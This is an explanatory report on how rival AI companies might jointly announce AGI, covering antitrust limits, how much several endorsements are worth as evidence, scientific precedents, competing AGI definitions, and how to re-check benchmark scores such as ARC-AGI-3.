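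By February 2026 members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also serves its members' commercial interests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using it to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from American models to improve their own. The Forum could easily host a joint AGI announcement, since it already has the members, the lawyers and a secure way to exchange documents. But its published mandate does not include testing whether a member's model is AGI. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also planning a separate standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.)

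A much more ambitious kind of consortium has been proposed but not created. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) described a single international institution with the exclusive right to train AI models above a set amount of computing power. A worldwide moratorium would make such training illegal anywhere else, and members would monitor and control the necessary hardware. The institution would work from one secure facility and focus on safety. A second proposal from the same month, *Taking control* (2023), would have governments create MAGIC and adds security clearances and an isolated computer network. It presents MAGIC as a replacement for the race between companies.

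If MAGIC announced AGI, it would have less commercial reason to exaggerate than OpenAI or Nvidia, because it would not depend on selling shares or chips. Its member governments might also distrust one another enough to check the work carefully. But nobody outside MAGIC would have a comparable model, and training one would be illegal. The public would have to rely on members to dispute a doubtful claim, and would learn of the dispute only if the security rules allowed members to speak.

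### What competition law lets rivals agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. As Holland & Knight explains, courts treat some agreements, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. They judge many other kinds of cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

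A joint statement that a system meets some definition does not limit anyone's output, so it would probably not be illegal per se. The preparations are more of a problem, because companies would have to discuss unreleased models and would probably settle on a date. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques among the safer subjects for rivals to share, and capabilities, training investment and release timing among the riskier ones, because companies compete on them. The results that would make a joint AGI claim credible are therefore close to the information that lawyers would tell the companies not to exchange. An outside reviewer could get around this by collecting each company's results separately and not passing them on, which would also stop the companies from influencing one another's verdicts.

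Companies can be sued over coordination even if they sign nothing. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for developers to coordinate a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their argument that this was an illegal deal that would make subscriptions less valuable. No court has endorsed that theory, but if several executives declared AGI on the same day and promised to slow down in response, their companies could expect a similar suit.

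The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). US law generally protects rivals who lobby the government together, so a joint AGI statement addressed to lawmakers would be legally safer than a private agreement about what to release.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, who saw no need for a waiver and said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on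 safety for several weeks.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One doubted that the law lets anyone limit competition for the sake of safety, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous, and the court rejected that defence. The US agencies had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors but withdrew them in December 2024. They were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, asked the agencies to explicitly protect cooperation on AI safety in the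 new guidelines.

Companies that had really built a system together would face less legal risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge genuine research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages owed by ventures that have notified the government. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, makes an economic case for such ventures on the grounds that a company cannot capture all the benefits of a basic discovery and so has less incentive to pursue one alone. But the law firm Holland & Knight thinks the Act only partly protects agreements to slow development.

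European law could also be an obstacle. *AI & antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers and concluded that several could breach Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. A promise to stop competing with a rival, like the one in OpenAI's charter, is an obvious candidate for scrutiny, even if the motive is good.

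### What outsiders lose

When one developer claims AGI, its rivals are best able to show that the claim is wrong. They have comparable models, staff who know how test scores can mislead, and enough computing power to repeat expensive experiments. They also benefit if the claim fails. Very few universities or journalists have any of these advantages. A joint announcement makes these potential critics co-authors, with their own reputations to protect.

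Smaller companies might still object. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's proposal that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for AI behind an antitrust waiver. But a smaller developer may not have a model good enough to reveal the flaws in the leaders' claim.

The strength of a joint announcement as evidence depends on whose system the companies are endorsing. If Anthropic signed a statement that OpenAI's model was AGI and its own was not, that would be strong evidence, because Anthropic would be helping a competitor against its own interest. If the two companies announced that they both had AGI, the evidence would be weaker, because each would be getting a valuable endorsement in return for giving one.

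A joint statement can also hide disagreement. Three separate reports might reveal that one company was nearly certain, another had doubts about long tasks and the third had tested only programming. A joint statement would probably contain only wording that all three could accept. Readers also wouldn't know if a fourth company had run the tests and declined to sign, unless someone disclosed it.

### What several signatures are worth

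Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a claim of AGI a 10% chance of being true before any announcement, and that a company is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 3). The odds before the announcement are 1 to 9. One company's endorsement multiplies them by 3, which gives odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a system is AGI, and a positive verdict is three times as likely if it is AGI as if it isn't. If a consortium runs one set of tests and issues one statement, the reader can multiply the odds by 3 only once, however many companies sign, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%. If three members each tested the system independently before signing, the reader can multiply by 3 three times, which gives 27 to 9, or 75%. With five members, the odds are 243 to 9, or about 96%.

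This multiplication assumes conditional independence, which means that if the system is not AGI, one company's mistake does not make another company more likely to make the same mistake. The companies may all agree because the system really is AGI, which is what their verdicts are meant to detect. The calculation fails if they could all agree for some other reason.

Shared data is one such reason. If the test questions had leaked into the developer's training data, every member that used them would see the same inflated score. Shared tests cause a similar problem, because a faulty answer key or a harness that gives the model too much help will mislead everyone who uses it. Shared funding can influence the people who sign. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and aicentral reports that its Anthropic stake added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. If Amazon,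 OpenAI and Anthropic all signed, their interests would be connected.

Even a modest chance of a shared error can make most of the extra signatures worthless. Suppose every member would sign if the claim were true, and each would have a one-in-three chance of signing if it were false. The ratio for each signature is still 3. Now suppose that if the claim is false, a flaw in a common test has a 20% chance of fooling all the members at once. The members make their other mistakes independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall chance of signing a false claim at one in three. The table gives the reader's final probability, again starting from 10%.

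| Members who sign | Entirely separate errors | 20% chance of a shared error | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 35% | 25% |
| 5 | 96% | 36% | 25% |

In the middle column, adding more members would never raise the probability above 36%. Even if the claim is false, there is at least a 20% chance that every member signs, so their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5. Getting above 36% would require a different test.

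Missing signatures can matter even more. Suppose instead that a member would sign 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A signature is still three times as likely if the claim is true, but a refusal is now seven times as likely if it is false (70% against 10%). If five companies tested the system separately, and three signed and two refused, the probability that the claim is true would fall to about 6%, below where it started. A reader who saw only the three signatures would put it at 75%. A consortium that wants to be believed should therefore name every company that ran the tests, including those that did not sign.

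### Four cases from science

On 26 June 2000, President Bill Clinton announced at the White House that two teams had produced a first draft of the human genome. Francis Collins led the publicly funded project, and Craig Venter ran the company Celera. The teams had competed bitterly until Ari Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, helped arrange a truce. The joint announcement settled the race as a tie, but the drafts were still incomplete. The teams didn't publish their papers until February 2001, and researchers didn't publish an essentially complete sequence until 2022. The two results were also not independent, because Celera had used the public project's data in its assembly.

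The genome announcement is the best precedent for rivals making a joint claim to share credit, and it shows that such a claim can be broadly right but premature. A joint AGI claim would be harder to check. Other scientists could check the public genome team's work because the team released its sequence online as it went along. Scientists also agreed on what a genome was and could measure how much was missing. No such measure exists for AGI, and companies do not usually publish their best models.

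Physicists came much closer to the ideal of separate verdicts in July 2012, when the teams running two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, ATLAS and CMS, each reported a new particle that looked like the long-sought Higgs boson. The teams were separate, with thousands of people each, and used different detectors. Each kept its analysts from seeing the crucial part of the data until they had settled on their methods. Both found the particle at nearly the same mass, about 134 times that of a proton. The teams shared a collider and much of their funding, but they were competing, and each would have been glad to find the other's mistakes. Shared funding therefore doesn't rule out independent verdicts if the groups still compete.

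The two teams also knew what they were looking for. Theory had predicted how a Higgs boson would decay, and physicists had agreed to claim a discovery only if random variation in the background had less than about a one in three million chance of producing so strong a signal. They still waited until the following March to call the new particle a Higgs boson with confidence. AI developers have no comparable theory of what AGI must do, so two companies could run separate tests and both measure the wrong thing.

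LIGO, an American observatory built to detect gravitational waves, tested its own scientists with a fake signal. In September 2010 a few insiders secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave from two colliding stars or black holes. Their colleagues knew that such tests happened, but not that this signal was one. They analysed it for months and prepared a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. The exercise showed that the team could find a real signal and gave everyone a reason to stay suspicious of exciting results.

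A consortium could borrow this method by secretly giving its testers a weaker model, or a system in which human experts supply some of the answers. If the testers declared that this was AGI, their verdict on the real candidate would be weak evidence. Repeated trials would also give a rough estimate of how often each member signs wrongly, to replace the invented figures in the calculations above. But LIGO could plant a faithful copy of a genuine wave because it could calculate what one would look like, whereas nobody can plant a system that everyone already accepts as AGI. The trials could therefore reveal false alarms, but not whether the testers would recognise real AGI.

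The fourth case shows that a statistically strong result can still be misinterpreted. In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had found a pattern in the oldest light in the universe and attributed it to gravitational waves from the first moments after the Big Bang. The signal was real and far too strong to be a fluke. But dust in our galaxy can produce a similar pattern, and BICEP2 had observed at only one frequency, which made it hard to distinguish dust from gravitational waves. The team had estimated the dust partly from a slide that scientists working on Planck, a European satellite, had shown at a conference. Planck's measurements, published that September, showed much more dust than the team had assumed. Early in 2015 the two groups analysed their data together and found no clear evidence of the waves, and the BICEP2 team gave up the claim.

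An AI model can likewise get a high score for the wrong reason, and repeating the test will only make the score more precise. BICEP2's mistake came to light within a year because a rival group, Planck, had better data on the dust and had not endorsed the original claim. If Planck's scientists had joined the March 2014 announcement, they would have had to contradict themselves to correct it. They could also observe the same sky without BICEP2's permission, whereas a company that doubts a rival's AGI claim can usually test only what the rival chooses to release.

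## Turning the word AGI into statements that can be checked

A reviewer's first job is to replace "AGI" with a statement that evidence could contradict. The people announcing AGI have rarely done this. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold in September. A reviewer could use one of several published definitions, but the same model can qualify as AGI under one and not under another.

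### What a checkable claim has to name

A definition that sounds precise can still leave a lot unspecified. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) asks which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort are meant by "better than the average human at cognitive tasks". A checkable claim has to name the abilities, the human comparison group, the level of reliability, the tools and cost allowed, and the exact system. For example, a company could claim that "the version of Astra on sale on 1 October 2026, with web search and a spreadsheet program, completes at least 90% of a fixed set of new bookkeeping tasks as well as the median bookkeeper, for no more than the bookkeeper would charge". An AGI claim would need many statements like this, each of which could turn out to be false.

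Whether a model passes a test of human-level ability can depend entirely on which people it is compared with. Most adults have never drafted a contract, so a model could easily beat the average adult at it and still be much worse than the average lawyer.

Reliability matters because AI models are partly random. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), warns that a system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. Small error rates also add up. A system that gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time will finish the whole job without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if the errors are independent.

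Tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Burnell and colleagues would therefore give the human participants the same tools as the AI. An AGI claim should also include the cost per task, because a system that needs $1 million of computing power per task is much less useful than one that needs $10, even if their answers are equally good.

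A claim of AGI should name the exact system, because companies have several. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof holds up, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it does not show that Astra could have found the proof. The claim should also name the harness, since Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much.

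### Definitions based on work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid. The definition makes no exception for physical work, so it seems to include nursing and plumbing, though OpenAI could say it only meant work done at a computer. "Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs someone to check every step, but not one that needs weekly guidance from a person. To confirm that a system met this definition, a reviewer would want to see it do whole jobs for months in a representative sample of occupations, and to compare its work with that of people who do those jobs for a living.

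The best argument for this definition is that employers have records of what their staff produce, how often they have to redo it and what it costs. As Tech Trenches puts it, people could check the charter's definition because it "pointed at payroll". The definition also addresses what governments and workers most want to know about AGI.

The main argument against defining AGI by economic value is that economic value and intelligence don't always go together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that the iPhone earned billions without being generally intelligent. This is a stronger objection to the profit test in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft than to OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to do the work better than people, not to make money. But the charter has a related problem, since a system could be better than most doctors at diagnosis and have no measurable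 effect on medical employment because the law requires a licensed doctor to sign.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, is the closest thing the company has to a test of its own definition of AGI. It consists of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which, so GDPval has a human comparison group, which many benchmarks lack. But it leaves out much of what separates a job from a single task, such as finding out what a client wants, fixing earlier problems and remembering past agreements.

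The newsletter Tech Trenches claims that OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials. The AGI Society's list of OpenAI's published results is consistent with this, since it includes tests of computer use, programming and automation but not GDPval. However, the AGI Society does not say the list is complete, so the claim still depends on one newsletter's reading of the launch materials. A reviewer could settle the matter by asking OpenAI whether it ran GDPval on Astra and, if so, what the score was.

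The published results that come closest to office work mostly compare Astra with older models. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement, but we can't infer from it how an office worker would have done.

Outsiders can run a variant called GDPval-AA, in which two models do the same task and another AI model picks the better result. The testing firm then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 led with a rating of 1785. These ratings only compare models with one another, so even the top score isn't evidence that a model outperforms people.

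### Definitions based on mental abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide that versatility and proficiency into ten abilities, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on human mental tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and only a system that scores 100% is AGI. The table gives the scores they published for two OpenAI models.

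| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Recalling knowledge without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed at simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
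| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

With this definition, developers can see exactly where a model falls short. Many of the tests are easy for people, such as spotting what is missing from a picture or recalling the gist of a story after a delay, so developers would find it harder to hide a basic weakness behind a few spectacular results. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe tasks rather than relying on a fixed set of questions, so if a developer has trained its model on the published examples, testers can rephrase them or write new ones.

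Critics have mostly objected to how the scores are combined. The total is an arithmetic mean, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) emphasises, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system can be generally intelligent if it earns nine points for speed but cannot retain anything new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They say a model with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

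This is a good objection to headlines such as "57% of the way to AGI", but it does not affect the verdict. A system must score 100% to pass, which requires full marks in every ability, whatever the weights.

The pass mark seems a bigger problem. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults are bad at calculus or can't tell which of two notes is higher. The four UC San Diego academics complained about this kind of standard.

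Google DeepMind's researchers took a different approach in 2023 and replaced the single threshold with grades. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems on both performance and generality, so that a superhuman chess program does not count as any kind of AGI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
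| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

According to Aguilera Briones, most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached when Morris and colleagues wrote. They also judge a system by what it can do rather than by how widely people use it, so a laboratory demonstration could be enough. The charter arguably allows this too, but because it emphasizes work, a reviewer would want to see the system doing actual jobs.

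Grades suit a technology that improves gradually, and they keep people who mean different levels by "AGI" from arguing as though they disagreed about the facts. But Scientific American pointed out that the 2023 paper did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must pass to count as general, or how to measure the human baseline. A company could therefore claim the "Competent" grade using tasks it had picked itself. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) describes the framework as only "purportedly" deflationary. The framework starts out as just a shared vocabulary for measuring AGI, but the choice of what to measure still affects which systems qualify.

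Burnell and colleagues filled in many of these gaps in March 2026. They list eight basic faculties (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two that combine them, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses. Testers would give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and calculate the percentage of adults the system beat on each faculty. The tasks should be private, and a third party should audit the tasks and the results.

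The 2023 paper, from the same company, used a different comparison group. Matching the median adult with a secondary education at legal reasoning is much easier than matching the median lawyer. A company that switched to the easier comparison could announce a breakthrough without improving its model.

Burnell and colleagues do not set a pass mark for AGI, but they discuss a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would manage that. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share must be higher, though it is surely well below half. A reviewer should therefore say whether the aim is to match a typical person or the typical score on each faculty.

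This proposal's main weakness is that nobody can carry it out yet. Burnell and colleagues admit that the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps, and that nobody has established what a weakness in one faculty would mean for real work. Some psychologists also reject the premise. Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, a profile of ten separate scores is still useful, but a single verdict of "AGI" is not.

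### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage that relies on a list of ten tasks rather than a theory of the mind. They agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't.

Ordinary adults might do four of the tasks: following the plot of a new film, doing the same for a new novel, writing a short biography without inventing facts, and learning a new video game within hours. Two require a professional: writing a sound legal brief and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The last four are at the limits of human ability: writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form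 that a computer can check.

The terms are more complete than most definitions. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million in computing power and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They allow some tailoring, but not ten completely separate systems, and they leave the verdict to a panel of judges they both accept. A sceptic and an optimist both signed, so neither can easily complain about the terms later.

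The pass mark is still very high. A system that did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or a professional can do would score only six. To reach eight, it would also need two of the four tasks at the limits of human ability, which supports Forrester's complaint that the bet partly tests for superintelligence. The two men also never agreed that a score below eight would show that AGI had not arrived. Marcus can fairly use the list to say that Astra has not provided this particular evidence of AGI, but its failure to write an Oscar-winning screenplay is weak evidence against AGI, much weaker than a failure to follow the plot of a film would be.

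Some of the tasks are also hard to judge. Only the mathematical one has a definite success rate, which a later clarification set at 20 out of 20 papers. For the books and screenplays, the verdict depends entirely on the judges' taste.

### GPT-6 Astra under three definitions

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published a comparison of Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 to the Marcus–Brundage bet. It concluded that no empirical test of AGI was generally accepted. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, even with tools. Astra had no results for other proposed components of general intelligence.

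The comparison sometimes relies on older models. For the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, it cites "prior GPT evidence" instead of a result for Astra. As Johnson mentions, researchers found in March 2025 that people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Astra would probably do at least as well, but a reviewer should label that as a prediction.

The public evidence isn't enough to determine whether Astra meets the charter's definition, because it includes no comparison of Astra with people across most occupations and no record of Astra holding a job for months.

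Astra is probably not AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. It appears to have no published score, and in August 2026 their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. But a reviewer can reject the claim without a full score, because one clear failure is enough. Long-term memory is the obvious ability to test. Forrester, which considers Astra a basic form of AGI, says that what it learned while playing ARC-AGI-3 disappeared at the end of the run. If Astra can't retain new information in ordinary use either, it cannot score 100%. Testers could easily check this by telling it a story and asking about it in a new session two days later.

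Even this simple test raises a question of definition. Suppose Astra passes because its software saved the story in a file and looked it up. Hendrycks and colleagues could count this as a failure of memory, because they regard similar workarounds, such as search tools and very long inputs, as ways of hiding a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues could count it as a success, because they would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge what it achieves rather than how.

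Under DeepMind's levels, Astra almost certainly qualifies as "Emerging AGI", but so did ChatGPT in 2023. Whether Astra is "Competent AGI" depends on a list of tasks that Morris and colleagues never supplied. Astra would beat the median skilled adult at many kinds of mathematics, but nobody has shown that it does so across a wide range of other skills.

So Astra is AGI at the lowest of DeepMind's grades, probably not AGI by the scored definition, and not shown to be AGI by its maker's own definition. Aguilera Briones found a similar split when checking the claim that earlier models were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence that AI had replaced workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise needs repeating,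 but the definitions would be hard to reconcile on any close reading.

### Setting the pass mark in advance

Critics accuse companies of choosing a definition after they have seen the results. Tech Trenches says OpenAI's definition of AGI shifted from economic work in its charter, to profit in its reported contract with Microsoft, to Brockman's personal judgement at the launch. Forrester accuses the critics of making the definition stricter once a model has met it.

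Both complaints can be right, for the same reason. Suppose there are ten reasonable definitions of AGI, and a system that is not AGI has a 10% chance of wrongly passing each one. If the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one, and its maker can then announce that result. A system that is AGI and has a 90% chance of passing each definition also has a 65% chance of failing at least one, and its critics can point to that failure. Real definitions overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but people who can choose their definition after seeing the results will often find one that suits them.

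Some changes of standard are fair. If a test turns out to have leaked into the training data, or a narrow program can pass it, researchers should replace it with a better test of the same ability, for the same comparison group. Asking for a Nobel-level discovery because a model has matched the average adult changes the definition of AGI.

Medical researchers are also tempted to pick their best result, so many journals require them to register a clinical trial's main outcome before the trial begins. An AI company could likewise publish its definition, pass mark, test conditions and choice of judge before testing a new model. It should also say how many attempts the model gets and when the judge may replace a faulty test. If the model passed, critics could still dislike the definition, but they couldn't say the company had picked it to fit the result. Critics who had accepted the terms beforehand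 would have to accept the verdict or explain why they had changed their minds.

The Marcus–Brundage bet is a good example because both men signed it on 30 December 2024, three years before its deadline. They have since had to clarify what counts as a biography and make the mathematical task easier, which suggests that even careful terms need a procedure for amending them.

Forrester's experience shows why the pass mark has to be exact. The consultancy says it published its criteria for AGI in August 2025 and applied them to Astra 13 months later. It required self-learning, collaboration and the building of software tools, and said that the first stage, "competent AGI", would work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". Forrester declared that Astra was AGI even though, by its own account, Astra was barely over the threshold for two of the three criteria and collaboration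 was "the thin leg". To its credit, Forrester chose its definition before seeing Astra. But a system that works in one domain under close supervision is not what most people mean by general, and because Forrester both wrote the criteria and did the grading, nobody else had to agree that Astra met them.

A company could also cheat by testing its model in private and then registering a pass mark just below the model's score. The best protection is for outsiders to write new questions after the company has fixed both the pass mark and the version of the model. The company could still register an easy definition, but people could see that it was easy before a successful result distracted them.

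It is too late to register anything for Astra, but a reviewer can still avoid most of the problem by using definitions published before the model existed. OpenAI's charter is the obvious choice for a claim by OpenAI, since the company wrote it in 2018 and can hardly dismiss its definition as a critic's.

Registering definitions of AGI cannot settle which one is right. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Aguilera Briones argues that more evidence about what AI can do may not end the disagreement either, because the definitions reflect different views of what is worth achieving. Aguilera Briones proposes examining who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. A reviewer could report a separate verdict under each registered definition, alongside this information, and let readers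 decide which definition they mean by AGI.

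## Checking the test scores

Once a company has fixed a definition and a pass mark, a reviewer can check whether its model reached that mark. Confirming the score is not enough, because it also depends on the software, settings and budget of the test. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 62.7% in one test on ARC-AGI-3 and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize ran both tests, and both scores are correct.

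### Re-running a benchmark

The reviewer needs the version of the model that produced the original score, which may not be the version on sale. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of static puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, it confirmed that this was a different version from the one tested. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the released model scored 53.0% at its medium reasoning setting, though the setting may explain some of the gap.

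Models also go out of date quickly. By December 2026, thezvi's *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. A company that claims AGI should therefore keep the exact model version behind the claim available until reviewers have finished with it.

Checking a score requires knowing the model's reasoning level as well as its version, because companies let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, it raised the published score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot get, and that it might change the score back.

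The test questions should be new to the model. Keeping them secret helps, but a developer can still train a model on millions of similar questions. ARC Prize thinks this happened with its first two benchmarks, perhaps by accident. Its paper on the third, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the puzzles were grids of numbers and the instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC-AGI's colour code. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC-AGI material, though this doesn't show that it had seen the secret puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the secret games different in kind from the public ones.

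The reviewer must then settle on one harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a harness can show the model a picture, a grid of symbols or a list of what changed since the last move. It can also give the model tools, manage its memory and control how often the model is called. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark specifies none of this. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built after studying three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the Duke harness. That harness supplied a good strategy for some games, so the model's score with it partly measured the researchers' skill.

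François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, has suggested a sensible rule. He would forbid harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but allow general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

A budget is necessary because more computing power often raises the score. o3 scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Both results are informative, but a company that publishes only the higher one should say what it cost.

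Reviewers also need a record of every run. Suppose a model averages 60% on a test, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. A company that runs the test five times and reports the best result will publish about 63.5% on average, without improving the model. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who commented on OpenAI's changing figures, call this kind of re-running "benchmaxxing". OpenAI did warn in its launch post that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that scores often shift just before a launch because the model and its settings are still changing. He wants companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a figure.

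Finally, the reviewer should report the uncertainty, which can be large when a test has few questions. OpenAI's post first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, then 78%, then 83%. These figures, and the others Forlini lists for that test, all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 41. If OpenAI used 41 problems, Fable's score went from 36 correct to 32 and then 34. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, a model that solves 36 of 41 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 95%. A lead of a few points on such a test is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

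### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. Each game has several levels and takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells.

For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions that a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the model took 20, the model gets 25%. If the model took 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the game's score and the last five-fifteenths, so a model that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games.

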